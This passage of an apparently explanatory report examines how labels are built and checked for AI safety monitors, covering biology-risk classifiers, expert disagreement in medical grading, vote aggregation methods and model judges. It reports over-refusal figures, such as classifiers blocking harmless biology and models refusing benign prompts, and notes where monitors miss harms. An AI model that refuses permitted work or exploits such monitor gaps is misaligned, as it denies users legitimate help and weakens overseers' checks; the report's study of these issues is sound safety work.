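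A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that a newer version of the system had an overall recall of 94.8% on biology, with 87.7% on users' prompts and 89.7% on the model's output. Specialists and OpenAI employees validated the examples, which came from real traffic, internal investigations and synthetic data. The test set was new, so the improvement over the agent's 83.8% may partly reflect easier examples. The card doesn't report precision, so readers can't tell how much harmless biology the system blocked.

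The three recall figures also suggest that the checks on prompts and output often miss the same conversations. Suppose the overall figure counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If the misses were unrelated, both checks would fail on about 1.3% of conversations (12.3% × 10.3%). The system missed 5.2%, about four times as many. Adding a second check helps less than it would if the misses were unrelated, and the same applies to adding a second labeller with the same training.

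Finding people to make these labels is also difficult. Most people who are skilled at testing safeguards don't know enough about biological risk to judge whether an answer is harmful. OpenAI says trainers with master's degrees and PhDs in biology helped create and validate its evaluation data. Labellers also need the vetting that Anthropic's contractors lacked, because they have to read dangerous material.

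### BioTIER keeps what specialists agree on

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built a smaller set of labels with more review of each one. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus to be included.

| Risk set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
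|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance: a narrow group of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related biology: harmless questions, many on sensitive topics | 144 | Everyone |

BioTIER tests whether models refuse requests, but a developer could use the same labels to test a monitor. The harmless prompts are especially useful because a system that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous prompts. Of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of prompts in the two restricted sets (96.4%) but also answered the smallest share of harmless prompts (76.3%). The harmless prompts it refused were mostly on topics close to the boundary between harmless and restricted.

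Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The labels stayed the same, so these shifts reflect changes in the models' behaviour, but they don't show whether either developer changed its policy on purpose.

The consensus rule makes each label more reliable, but it removes prompts that specialists disagree on. Suppose half of the draft prompts are clear and half are contested, and that each of three reviewers independently accepts the proposed label on 98% of the clear prompts and 70% of the contested ones. All three would then accept about 94% of the clear prompts and 34% of the contested ones, so the contested share would fall from 50% of the drafts to 27% of the finished set.

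Nobody filters users' requests this way, so a monitor could do well on BioTIER and still be erratic on requests that specialists would disagree about. Developers most need to know how their monitors handle those requests. Keeping the rejected drafts, with each reviewer's vote, would let a developer test the monitor on them separately.

Consensus also depends on who takes part. The writers came from virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields, and a group made up mainly of vaccine developers might set different risk thresholds. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that judgements about risk thresholds are subjective and that some edge cases may remain.

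The harmless prompts are also generally shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, so a monitor could score well partly by treating long, practical requests as dangerous. The set includes some detailed, practical questions about ordinary laboratory techniques, and comparing results on harmless and restricted prompts of similar length and detail would show how much the monitor relies on these cues.

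The labels apply to requests, not to models' answers. Marshall and colleagues count any substantive answer to a restricted prompt as a failure, even if the answer is wrong, which is sensible for a test of refusals. But a monitor that checks answers needs labels on the answers, and someone has to decide whether a dangerous-looking answer that wouldn't work counts as harmful.

### Examples generated from written rules

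A few hundred prompts are enough for a test, but training a classifier usually takes far more. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates training prompts. Its staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals.

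A language model trained to be helpful, without the usual training to avoid harm, writes questions that cover these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues expand the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, and add harmless text that contractors helped to collect. They then train a classifier on the resulting set.

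Labelling takes almost no extra effort under this method, because the model is told what kind of text to write and that instruction serves as the label. Experts write and check the rules instead of judging thousands of texts. A mistake in a rule will affect every example generated from it, but experts can fix them all at once by correcting the rule and generating new examples. With hand labelling, mistakes are scattered and someone has to find them one by one.

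A model told to write a harmful answer may produce one that is too vague or inaccurate to help anyone, and that answer would still be labelled harmful unless it was a refusal. This error matters less here than it would in a monitor of factual accuracy, because blocking useless instructions for something dangerous does little damage. But it could teach the classifier to flag any text that merely sounds dangerous.

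Sharma and colleagues found that specifying permitted content, as well as restricted content, was essential to keep the classifier from blocking too much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a model that should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A classifier given only the restricted example might learn to flag chemistry in general.

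*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which is still trained on synthetic examples. It includes a probe of the protected model's internal activity. Each training label covers a whole exchange between user and model, but the probe has to produce a prediction at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that paragraph.

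Cunningham and colleagues avoid this without asking anyone to mark the exact sentence where the harm begins. They give more weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is high, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has little effect on training, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block.

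They also tried soft labels, which store a probability instead of a yes or no. A larger classifier supplied the probabilities, and the probe performed about as well as with the original labels. The larger classifier was also a constitutional classifier, so its soft labels could reduce the effect of odd examples but were unlikely to correct a mistake in the rules.

In published measures of excessive blocking, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while the newer system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs, their version of the older one refused only 0.073% of traffic. On that comparison, the new design cut refusals by about a third, and most of the 87% drop came from other changes.

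The 0.05% also includes correct flags, so it is best read as an upper limit on false alarms. It doesn't measure missed harms. To assess those, Anthropic relied on people deliberately trying to defeat the classifiers. These testers' requests may differ from those of real users with bad intentions.

### The rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it chose to block almost all biology requests. If a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. People who asked about their own lab results got the weaker model, as did anyone who asked about something dangerous.

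Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and released it in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change should mostly help people with health and educational questions, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

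The new classifier allowed many of the same requests that the old one had blocked, so anyone who reuses these labels needs to know which version of the rules produced them. Even under the new rules, some blocked content is very likely harmless, because Anthropic includes a safety margin. A developer who labeled every blocked example as dangerous would train a monitor to treat that content as dangerous too.

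Anthropic did not disclose how many harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the change. It reports only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't measure missed requests. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 50 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 1,500 on the same traffic. The drop would be 85% whether the new classifier caught all 50 harmful requests or only 25.

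Biologists could find out by labelling the most suspicious of the 8,500 requests that the new classifier allows, plus a small random sample of the rest.

OpenAI published both sides of a similar trade-off for the refusals it trains into its models, so readers can judge whether it was worthwhile. In a test, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, avoided refusing 98.9% of harmless biology requests, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

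### WMDP questions as hazards and as false alarms

Some developers take labels from datasets built for another purpose. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge. Marshall and colleagues note that researchers widely use its biology questions as a proxy for a model's capability for malicious use. Researchers also use WMDP to test unlearning, the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

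Addagada (2026), in *Semalith v1.4*, instead counts flags on the same questions as errors on educational content, because "WMDP prompts are not harmful". Semalith, a small safety classifier designed mainly for financial services and AI agents, flagged 46.3% of 1,273 WMDP biology questions and 36.0% of 408 chemistry questions. The previous version had flagged 41.5% of the biology questions, so the increase of nearly five points counts as a worse result here but would be an improvement if the questions were labeled dangerous.

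The paper is inconsistent about this. Elsewhere, Addagada compares the previous version of Semalith with PromptGuard-2, a Meta classifier that flags almost everything, and lists WMDP among the tests on which PromptGuard-2 did significantly better. That result makes sense only if flagging a WMDP question counts as correct.

Both readings are reasonable. A model that answers most of the questions correctly may know things that would help someone build a weapon. But a student could ask any one of them for ordinary reasons, and the answer might be in a textbook. The confusion arises because WMDP's labels record which option is correct, not whether a model should answer. A developer who wants to test a monitor on these questions would first have to label each one under a stated policy.

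Labels from a database category have a similar problem. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called BioSafe-Guard to screen requests for protein designs. They used 300 requests based on proteins that a public database lists as toxins and 300 based on other proteins. The database is manually reviewed, so these labels are consistent and easy to obtain. In cross-validation, the classifier scored 0.992 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

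That score shows that the classifier can identify a protein's category from a request. The category describes what a protein does in nature, not what the user intends or how much an answer would help. Research like the work that led to captopril would be classed with toxins. Quan and colleagues chose not to test any model-generated sequences in a laboratory, because they did not want to create sequences with confirmed harmful effects. That was responsible, but it leaves the real danger of the sequences unknown.

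### Labels that outsiders can't check

Secrecy makes all of these labels harder to assess. Detailed examples of dangerous content could help people who want to cause harm, and some of the best experts work with classified information. Anthropic faced both problems when it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

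The NNSA could not share classified knowledge with Anthropic, so it wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because it could not share its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless, which it generated using example prompts from the agency. It sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. The two organisations repeated this cycle to improve the classifier.

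In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Its only errors were missed concerning prompts, which were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that would wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless prompts over the long run could still flag none in a sample that small.

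Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter in use if concerning conversations are rare. Real traffic was also messier than the test. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

Synthetic prompts let the agency's experts check labels without reading private conversations. But the examples they checked were clear and invented, and Anthropic's staff had to judge the ambiguous real ones. If some warning signs were too sensitive to put on the shared list, neither the classifier nor its test labels would reflect them.

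OpenAI also keeps some of its labelling material secret. For the GPT-5.6 card, it developed four scenarios involving new biological threats but did not publish them because the descriptions could be hazardous. It showed them to selected outside organisations and used their input to create six test tasks. The safeguards had a recall of 93.5% on important prompts from these tasks, but the public can't judge whether the prompts were hard or the labels sensible.

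BioTIER has the same limitation. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one of its most dangerous themes, which Marshall and colleagues did not name for safety reasons. They call this a blind spot, but many developers may have considered the risk and chosen a different threshold for refusal. Determining which explanation is right would require reading the prompts, which SecureBio shares only on request, for legitimate testing of models.

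## Settling on a label when experts disagree

BioTIER's specialists could leave out the prompts they disagreed on, but a developer usually has to turn conflicting verdicts into a label. The best way to do that depends on why the experts disagree.

### Why two experts give different labels

Suppose two doctors read the same section of an answer and only one of them flags it. The table lists five possible reasons.

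| Reason | Example | What would settle the label |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One doctor read past a dose of 2,000 mg | Pointing out the dose |
| Missing information | The user asked about "my son" without giving his age or weight | Adding the facts, or labelling the section "cannot tell" |
| A vague criterion | The guide asks whether the answer recommends urgent care "when appropriate" | A guide that lists the symptoms |
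| A difference in values | One doctor thinks a chatbot should always say that it is not a clinician | A decision by whoever sets the policy |
| An open question | Reliable sources contradict each other | Nothing yet, so the label should record the dispute |

The votes look the same in all five cases, so a developer also needs the doctors' reasons. An easy test is to show each doctor what the other wrote. A doctor who made a careless mistake will usually concede at once, while one with different values will probably understand the objection but keep their verdict.

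### HealthBench's physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench is one of the few medical datasets large enough to study disagreement in detail. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, it has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 grading criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. To check the automatic grading, OpenAI had physicians judge models' answers against 34 criteria that had strong support among physicians. For each answer and criterion, a physician recorded "met" or "not met".

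Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. About 77% of the judgements were "met", so physicians who chose "met" at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the labels came from each source.

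| Source | Share of variation in labels |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded the answer | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that the physicians were about equally strict overall, though equally strict physicians can still fail different answers. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the harshest and most lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

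The unexplained 81.8% includes both disagreement and real differences in the quality of the answers, because the analysis had no separate term for the individual answer. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed implies that disagreement accounts for about 60% of all the variation in labels. Real differences in quality probably account for another 20% or so.

Missing or ambiguous information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on whether the conversation left out necessary facts or was ambiguous, and on whether the medicine itself was uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or ambiguous information, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

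That last result doesn't show that doctors agree about unsettled medicine, because a criterion may cover only whether the answer says the evidence is uncertain, and two doctors can agree on that without agreeing on a treatment. Missing information also had only a modest effect, since these categories explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but developers can still act on it. If a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight, the criterion "asks for the weight before giving a dose" is much easier to label than "gives a suitable dose".

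We can't tell from the data whether most splits were slips or lasting differences of judgement. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so a split was one against one, and we don't know whether a third physician would have chosen pass or fail. No physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, cells that look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous. The pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement would come from physicians who might have graded the same case differently a second time.

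### How the choice of expert changes the monitor

A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who use the genetic changes in a patient's tumour to choose a treatment. For *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, to test AI systems that check such choices. The reference labels classify each drug as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given.

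Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the reference labels. One matched all 50 and the other matched 34, for a kappa of 0.55. The second oncologist matched 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels but only one of the 10 "insufficient information" labels.

In seven of the 16 disagreements, the case left out facts that the benchmark's definitions required, such as earlier treatment or how well the patient coped with daily life. The first oncologist applied the definitions strictly, while the second accepted the available genetic evidence. Three more disagreements concerned crizotinib, which is approved for one kind of tumour but may not be the best drug for it.

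The first oncologist's perfect score shows that a specialist can apply the definitions, but it doesn't show that the definitions reflect good practice. The 16 disagreements also overstate how often the two would differ on ordinary cases, because Ashrafi and colleagues drew 30 of the 50 from cases where AI systems had disagreed.

They deliberately left the disagreements unresolved and treated them as a finding. A developer training a monitor would have to choose between the two oncologists' labels. A monitor trained on the first oncologist's labels would learn to stop a recommendation whenever the file lacked certain facts, while one trained on the second's would learn to let many of those recommendations through. The developer should decide how much missing information to tolerate and state it in the labelling guide before anyone starts work.

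In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) tested how much models' advice would differ if each model learned from a different doctor. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow had rated the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another dataset. The models' average pairwise kappa was only 0.255. The models also differed in how many patients they rated A among those who later left intensive care alive, so a hospital using such a model to plan discharges would get different advice depending on whose labels the model was trained on.

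The models predicted poorly, and with only 60 training examples, a few different labels can change a model a lot. A larger dataset would probably narrow the gaps, but it would not remove a consistent difference in how cautious the consultants were.

### When a majority vote is wrong

The usual way to settle a split is a majority vote, which works well if the labellers are about equally good, make unrelated mistakes and are usually right. Labellers searching for errors often fail the last condition, and adding voters then makes the result worse. If each labeller independently catches 30% of errors, a majority vote among three catches 22%, and a majority vote among 21 catches less than 3%.

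An extra vote can also settle a label. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one more physician's rating resolved 2,537 of 2,770 undecided items. This is a practical way to finish a dataset, but a two-to-one vote is weak evidence about a hard case.

Majority voting does particularly badly when one labeller is much better than the others. Suppose 5% of sections contain an error. Expert A catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound sections, while experts B and C each catch 30% and wrongly flag 1%. If only A flags a section, the majority verdict is "no error", even though the section has about a 54% chance of containing one, assuming the experts make mistakes independently.

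If the three experts' mistakes are independent, the probability of this pattern of votes is:

- with an error: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.0221
- without an error: 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0186

The chance that the section contains an error is therefore 0.0221 / (0.0221 + 0.0186), or about 54%. With A's flag alone, it would have been 70%. The other two experts' silence lowers it only a little, because they miss most errors.

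Over the whole dataset, the majority would catch 47% of errors, while A alone would catch 90%. But 98% of the majority's flags would be correct, compared with 70% of A's. Using the majority might therefore be a good way to collect clear examples of errors, but it would be a bad way to decide which sections are sound, because it misses more than half of the errors.

### Estimating who is reliable

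Developers seldom know each expert's recall in advance. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate it from the votes alone. The method estimates how often each labeller gives each verdict on each kind of item, so it can treat someone who misses errors differently from someone who raises false alarms.

The method commonly starts by treating the majority vote as correct and counting how often each labeller matches it, which gives provisional recall and false-alarm rates. It uses those rates to calculate the chance of an error in each section, as in the example above. It then re-estimates the labellers' rates, weighting each section by that chance, and repeats both steps until the rates barely change.

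If 10,000 sections followed the example exactly, the first round would give a 9% chance of an error in each section that only A flagged. B and C look better than they are in this round because their own votes helped form the majority. The second round gives 14%, and later rounds move towards 54%. The estimate rises because the pattern of agreement is exactly what a strong A and a weak B and C would produce. When B flags a section, A also flags it 56% of the time, but C does so only 19% of the time.

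Passonneau and Carpenter describe a similar case in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). Two of three annotators choose one category, but the model gives it only an 11% chance of being right, because the category is rare and the third annotator is more reliable. They also point out that the model gives a probability for each label, which an agreement score for the whole dataset can't provide.

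The method needs enough people to label the same items. If the same two people label everything, their votes supply three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence of errors, plus each person's recall and false-alarm rate). With three people, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough in principle. The estimates are less certain when errors are rare, because each person's recall is then estimated from a small number of items.

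A more serious problem is that the basic model assumes experts make mistakes independently. The table shows how the example changes if B and C always give the same verdict, perhaps because they trained together or consult the same chatbot.

| Who flags the section | Majority vote | Chance of an error, independent mistakes | Chance of an error, B and C always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | No error | 54% | 63% |
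| B and C, but not A | Error | 83% | 14% |

When B and C always agree, their two flags provide only as much evidence as one. A developer who assumes the flags are independent will put the chance of an error at 83% when it is actually 14%. If the developer also estimates reliability from the votes, the method will rate B and C as reliable and A as erratic because B and C always agree.

Adding labellers won't necessarily produce the right label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method of combining votes that assumes labellers make mistakes independently can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many labellers vote, even if each one does better than chance. The paper is about AI judges, but the proof applies equally to people whose mistakes are related.

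Labellers tend to make mistakes on the same items even when they don't copy each other, because some items are harder than others. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, note that almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. One alternative, GLAD, gives every item a difficulty score. But GLAD assumes that a labeller is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). This assumption fits the example badly, since B misses 70% of errors but wrongly flags only 1% of sound sections.

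Sylolypavan and colleagues used a simpler method, taking a majority vote among only the consultants whose ratings a model could learn to reproduce. A model trained on that vote had an F1 score of 0.438, compared with 0.254 for one trained on the vote of all 11 consultants. Consistency is a useful sign of care, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model could perfectly reproduce the ratings of a consultant who rated every patient C.

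### Discussion

Having labellers talk through a disagreement works best when it comes from a slip or a misunderstanding, because one of them can point to the dose or the line in the guide. The discussion also shows the developer which instructions people misread. But a more senior or confident labeller may win the argument without being right. A developer who records each verdict before and after the discussion can see who changed their mind and why.

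Discussion is less likely to settle a difference in values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice answers they had rated differently. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers.

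The psychiatrists differed most on whether an answer made an AI's limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale, saying a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2.

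The two psychiatrists never discussed those 170 answers, so the study doesn't show whether they could have reached a compromise. But each would have had to give up a considered position, and the label would have reflected their negotiation rather than either one's judgment.

The Dawid-Skene method would also fail in this case. Someone who gives nearly every answer the same rating provides almost no information about which answers are better, so the method would give the stricter psychiatrist's ratings little weight. It would do the same if the psychiatrist had rated carelessly instead of applying a demanding standard that almost every answer failed.

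### Adjudicators

An adjudicator gives a project a definite answer and somebody responsible for it. Raykar and colleagues say that teams building software to detect cancer often use an adjudicator when there is no clear majority among the readers. Adjudication suits cases where the adjudicator has something the first labellers lacked, such as more time, a relevant specialty or access to the sources.

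Seniority alone is a weaker reason to let an expert settle a disagreement. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that intensive care has "super experts" who are reliably better than their colleagues, although they could not test this directly because they did not know which consultants were senior. Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators disagreed on about a quarter of sections. A project with a single adjudicator has no second verdict to reveal such disagreement.

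Giving the adjudicator some sections that all the labellers passed, along with the disputed ones, would help to estimate how many errors everyone missed. It would also stop the adjudicator from assuming that every section contains an error. Ideally, the adjudicator would give a verdict before reading anyone else's comments, then look up the disputed claim. A second adjudicator would ideally judge a sample of the same sections.

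### Clearer criteria

Rewriting a criterion helps if people interpret it differently. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians who applied the same criteria to chatbots' answers. The groups often differed most on plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or what follow-up the patient needed. Stating in a guide whether an implied warning counts could settle many of these cases.

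Better wording can only reduce disagreement so far, however. In HealthBench, differences between criteria explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians had already vetted those criteria, so rewording might help more with a rougher first draft.

Detailed rules can also lead annotators to agree on a bad label, and a model trained on their labels will learn the mistake. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give an example from a project that labelled relationships in news text. Its guide told annotators to treat geographic relationships as fixed, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to get away from the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital.

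Splitting the psychiatrists' criterion in two would work better. Both psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer says that it comes from an AI, since that is a yes or no question. Whether every answer must say so is a policy question, which the developer can decide separately, as with harm labels in biology.

### Soft labels

If three of five doctors flag a section, the developer can keep some of the disagreement by storing a soft label of 0.6 instead of "error". Raykar and colleagues describe a way to train on soft labels with software that accepts only yes-or-no labels. For a label of 0.8, the developer adds eight copies of the example marked "yes" and two marked "no". The model then learns to give similar text a probability near 0.8.

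The share of votes is often a poor estimate of the chance of an error. In the example with experts A, B and C, one flag out of three gives a soft label of 0.33, while the calculation that accounts for their reliability gives 0.54. The gap is larger if every labeller has low recall. Suppose each doctor notices a certain kind of dosing error only 21% of the time. The soft labels will average 0.21 even though every such dose is wrong, and a monitor trained on them will predict how often doctors notice the error instead of how likely the dose is to be wrong. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the monitor would pass almost all of these errors.

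With two labellers per item, soft labels are also very coarse, since they can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Averaging can also produce a label that represents neither labeller's view. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 because it recommends a therapist and another gives it a 2 because it has no disclaimer, the model can't learn either standard from the average of 3.

Soft labels work better when they come from a method such as Dawid-Skene, or from many labellers who each have a good chance of noticing the problem. Keeping the individual votes and reasons is also useful, because an average doesn't preserve them.

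### One truth or a spread of opinion

Researchers who use methods like Dawid and Skene's usually assume that every item has one correct label and that disagreement means someone got it wrong. That assumption suits cancer detection. In Raykar and colleagues' study, radiologists often disagreed about whether a suspicious region was malignant, but a biopsy could usually show who was right, even when the wrong verdict was well reasoned.

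Aroyo and Welty reject this assumption and argue that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to consensus. In their experiments, people read medical sentences and chose the relationship each one expressed between two terms. One sentence said that patients given gadolinium agents, which are used in scans, showed signs of a disease. Some readers chose "side effect" and others chose "cause", and Aroyo and Welty consider both reasonable. Medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. They were also more likely than non-experts to mark a relationship that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state.

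These experiments support keeping a spread of labels when the question is what a text means or implies, but much less strongly when the question is whether the text is correct. Whether gadolinium causes the disease depends on what happens to patients, regardless of how people read the sentence.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues more moderately that some variation is genuine, because a task is subjective or has several plausible answers, and that developers lose it when they force every item into one label. According to Plank, the variation affects data, training and testing. The paper also lists public datasets that keep every annotator's label.

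How much disagreement is genuine, rather than the result of error, depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers, and that analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error. In that task, people can reasonably prefer different answers. In Cecil and Freedman's data, however, medical experts upheld most of the first-pass flags, which suggests that most disagreements there arose because one annotator had missed something.

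Annotators can also appear to agree when they don't. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that annotators often suppress their own judgement because they may lose pay if they depart from what the client expects. Much of this research concerns crowd workers and subjects such as offensive language. But a doctor whose contract depends on matching other doctors has a similar reason to keep quiet about a doubtful section, and a monitor can't learn from unrecorded objections.

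*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional methods did. In medicine, it might keep a consistent difference between emergency doctors and general practitioners but discard one person's random clicks. With only two or three experts from each specialty, however, it would be hard to tell a group's view from an individual's.

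Preserving the spread of opinion is expensive. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 people per sentence to get a stable distribution of answers. At the $25 per reading assumed in the earlier budgets, 15 doctors would cost $375 per answer, or $375,000 for a test set of 1,000. Most developers could afford this only for a small set of answers they already know are contentious.

A monitor has to flag an answer or let it through, whichever view its developer takes. If there is one truth, the decision depends on the chance of an error and how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, if missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The section that only A flagged is far more likely than that to contain an error, so the monitor should flag it even though the majority passed it.

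If the disagreement is about values, more data can show how many experts object to an answer, but the developer still has to decide how many objections are enough to flag it, or whose objections count. A company might flag any answer about suicide that at least a fifth of psychiatrists consider unsafe, but flag an answer for its tone only if a majority object.

For this reason, a monitor's output should distinguish a probable error from a divided opinion. If there is a 54% chance that a dose is wrong, someone can look up the limit and correct the answer before a patient acts on it. But the developer has to decide whether a chatbot should include a disclaimer that 54% of psychiatrists would want, because there is no correct answer to look up.

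## Using a model to produce the labels

Expert labels for 10,000 answers would cost $250,000 at the $25 per reading assumed in the earlier budgets. A language model can label them for a small fraction of that. Developers use models to label answers in four ways, each with a typical failure.

| Use | Steps | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | The model reads an answer, often with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and its verdict becomes the label | The model passes errors that it lacks the knowledge to recognise |
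| Proposing errors | The model lists suspected errors, and a person accepts or rejects each one | Nobody reads the text that the model passed |
| Planting errors | The model changes a correct text to include an error, and the change supplies the label | The planted errors are unlike real ones, or are not errors at all |
| Checking existing labels | The model labels the items again, and people review those where it contradicts the old label | Mistakes that the model shares with the first labeller stay in the data |

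GPT-5 flagged possible errors for Cecil and Freedman's medical experts, who could reject its false alarms. When a model grades answers on its own, its false alarms stay in the data.

### How well LLM judges match experts

Agreement between model judges and experts depends heavily on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The studies used different statistics, so these ranges are only a rough guide. GPT models served as judges in 36 of the studies, and 13 studies involved no human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that reliability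 again varied substantially between tasks.

When doctors disagree, no judge can match all of them, so low agreement does not always mean that the judge is bad. On HealthBench, models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.57 to 0.73).

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* compares ten physicians with nine models at judging whether short answers to German exam-style questions were correct. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, reached only 0.327. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they may be capable of better results.

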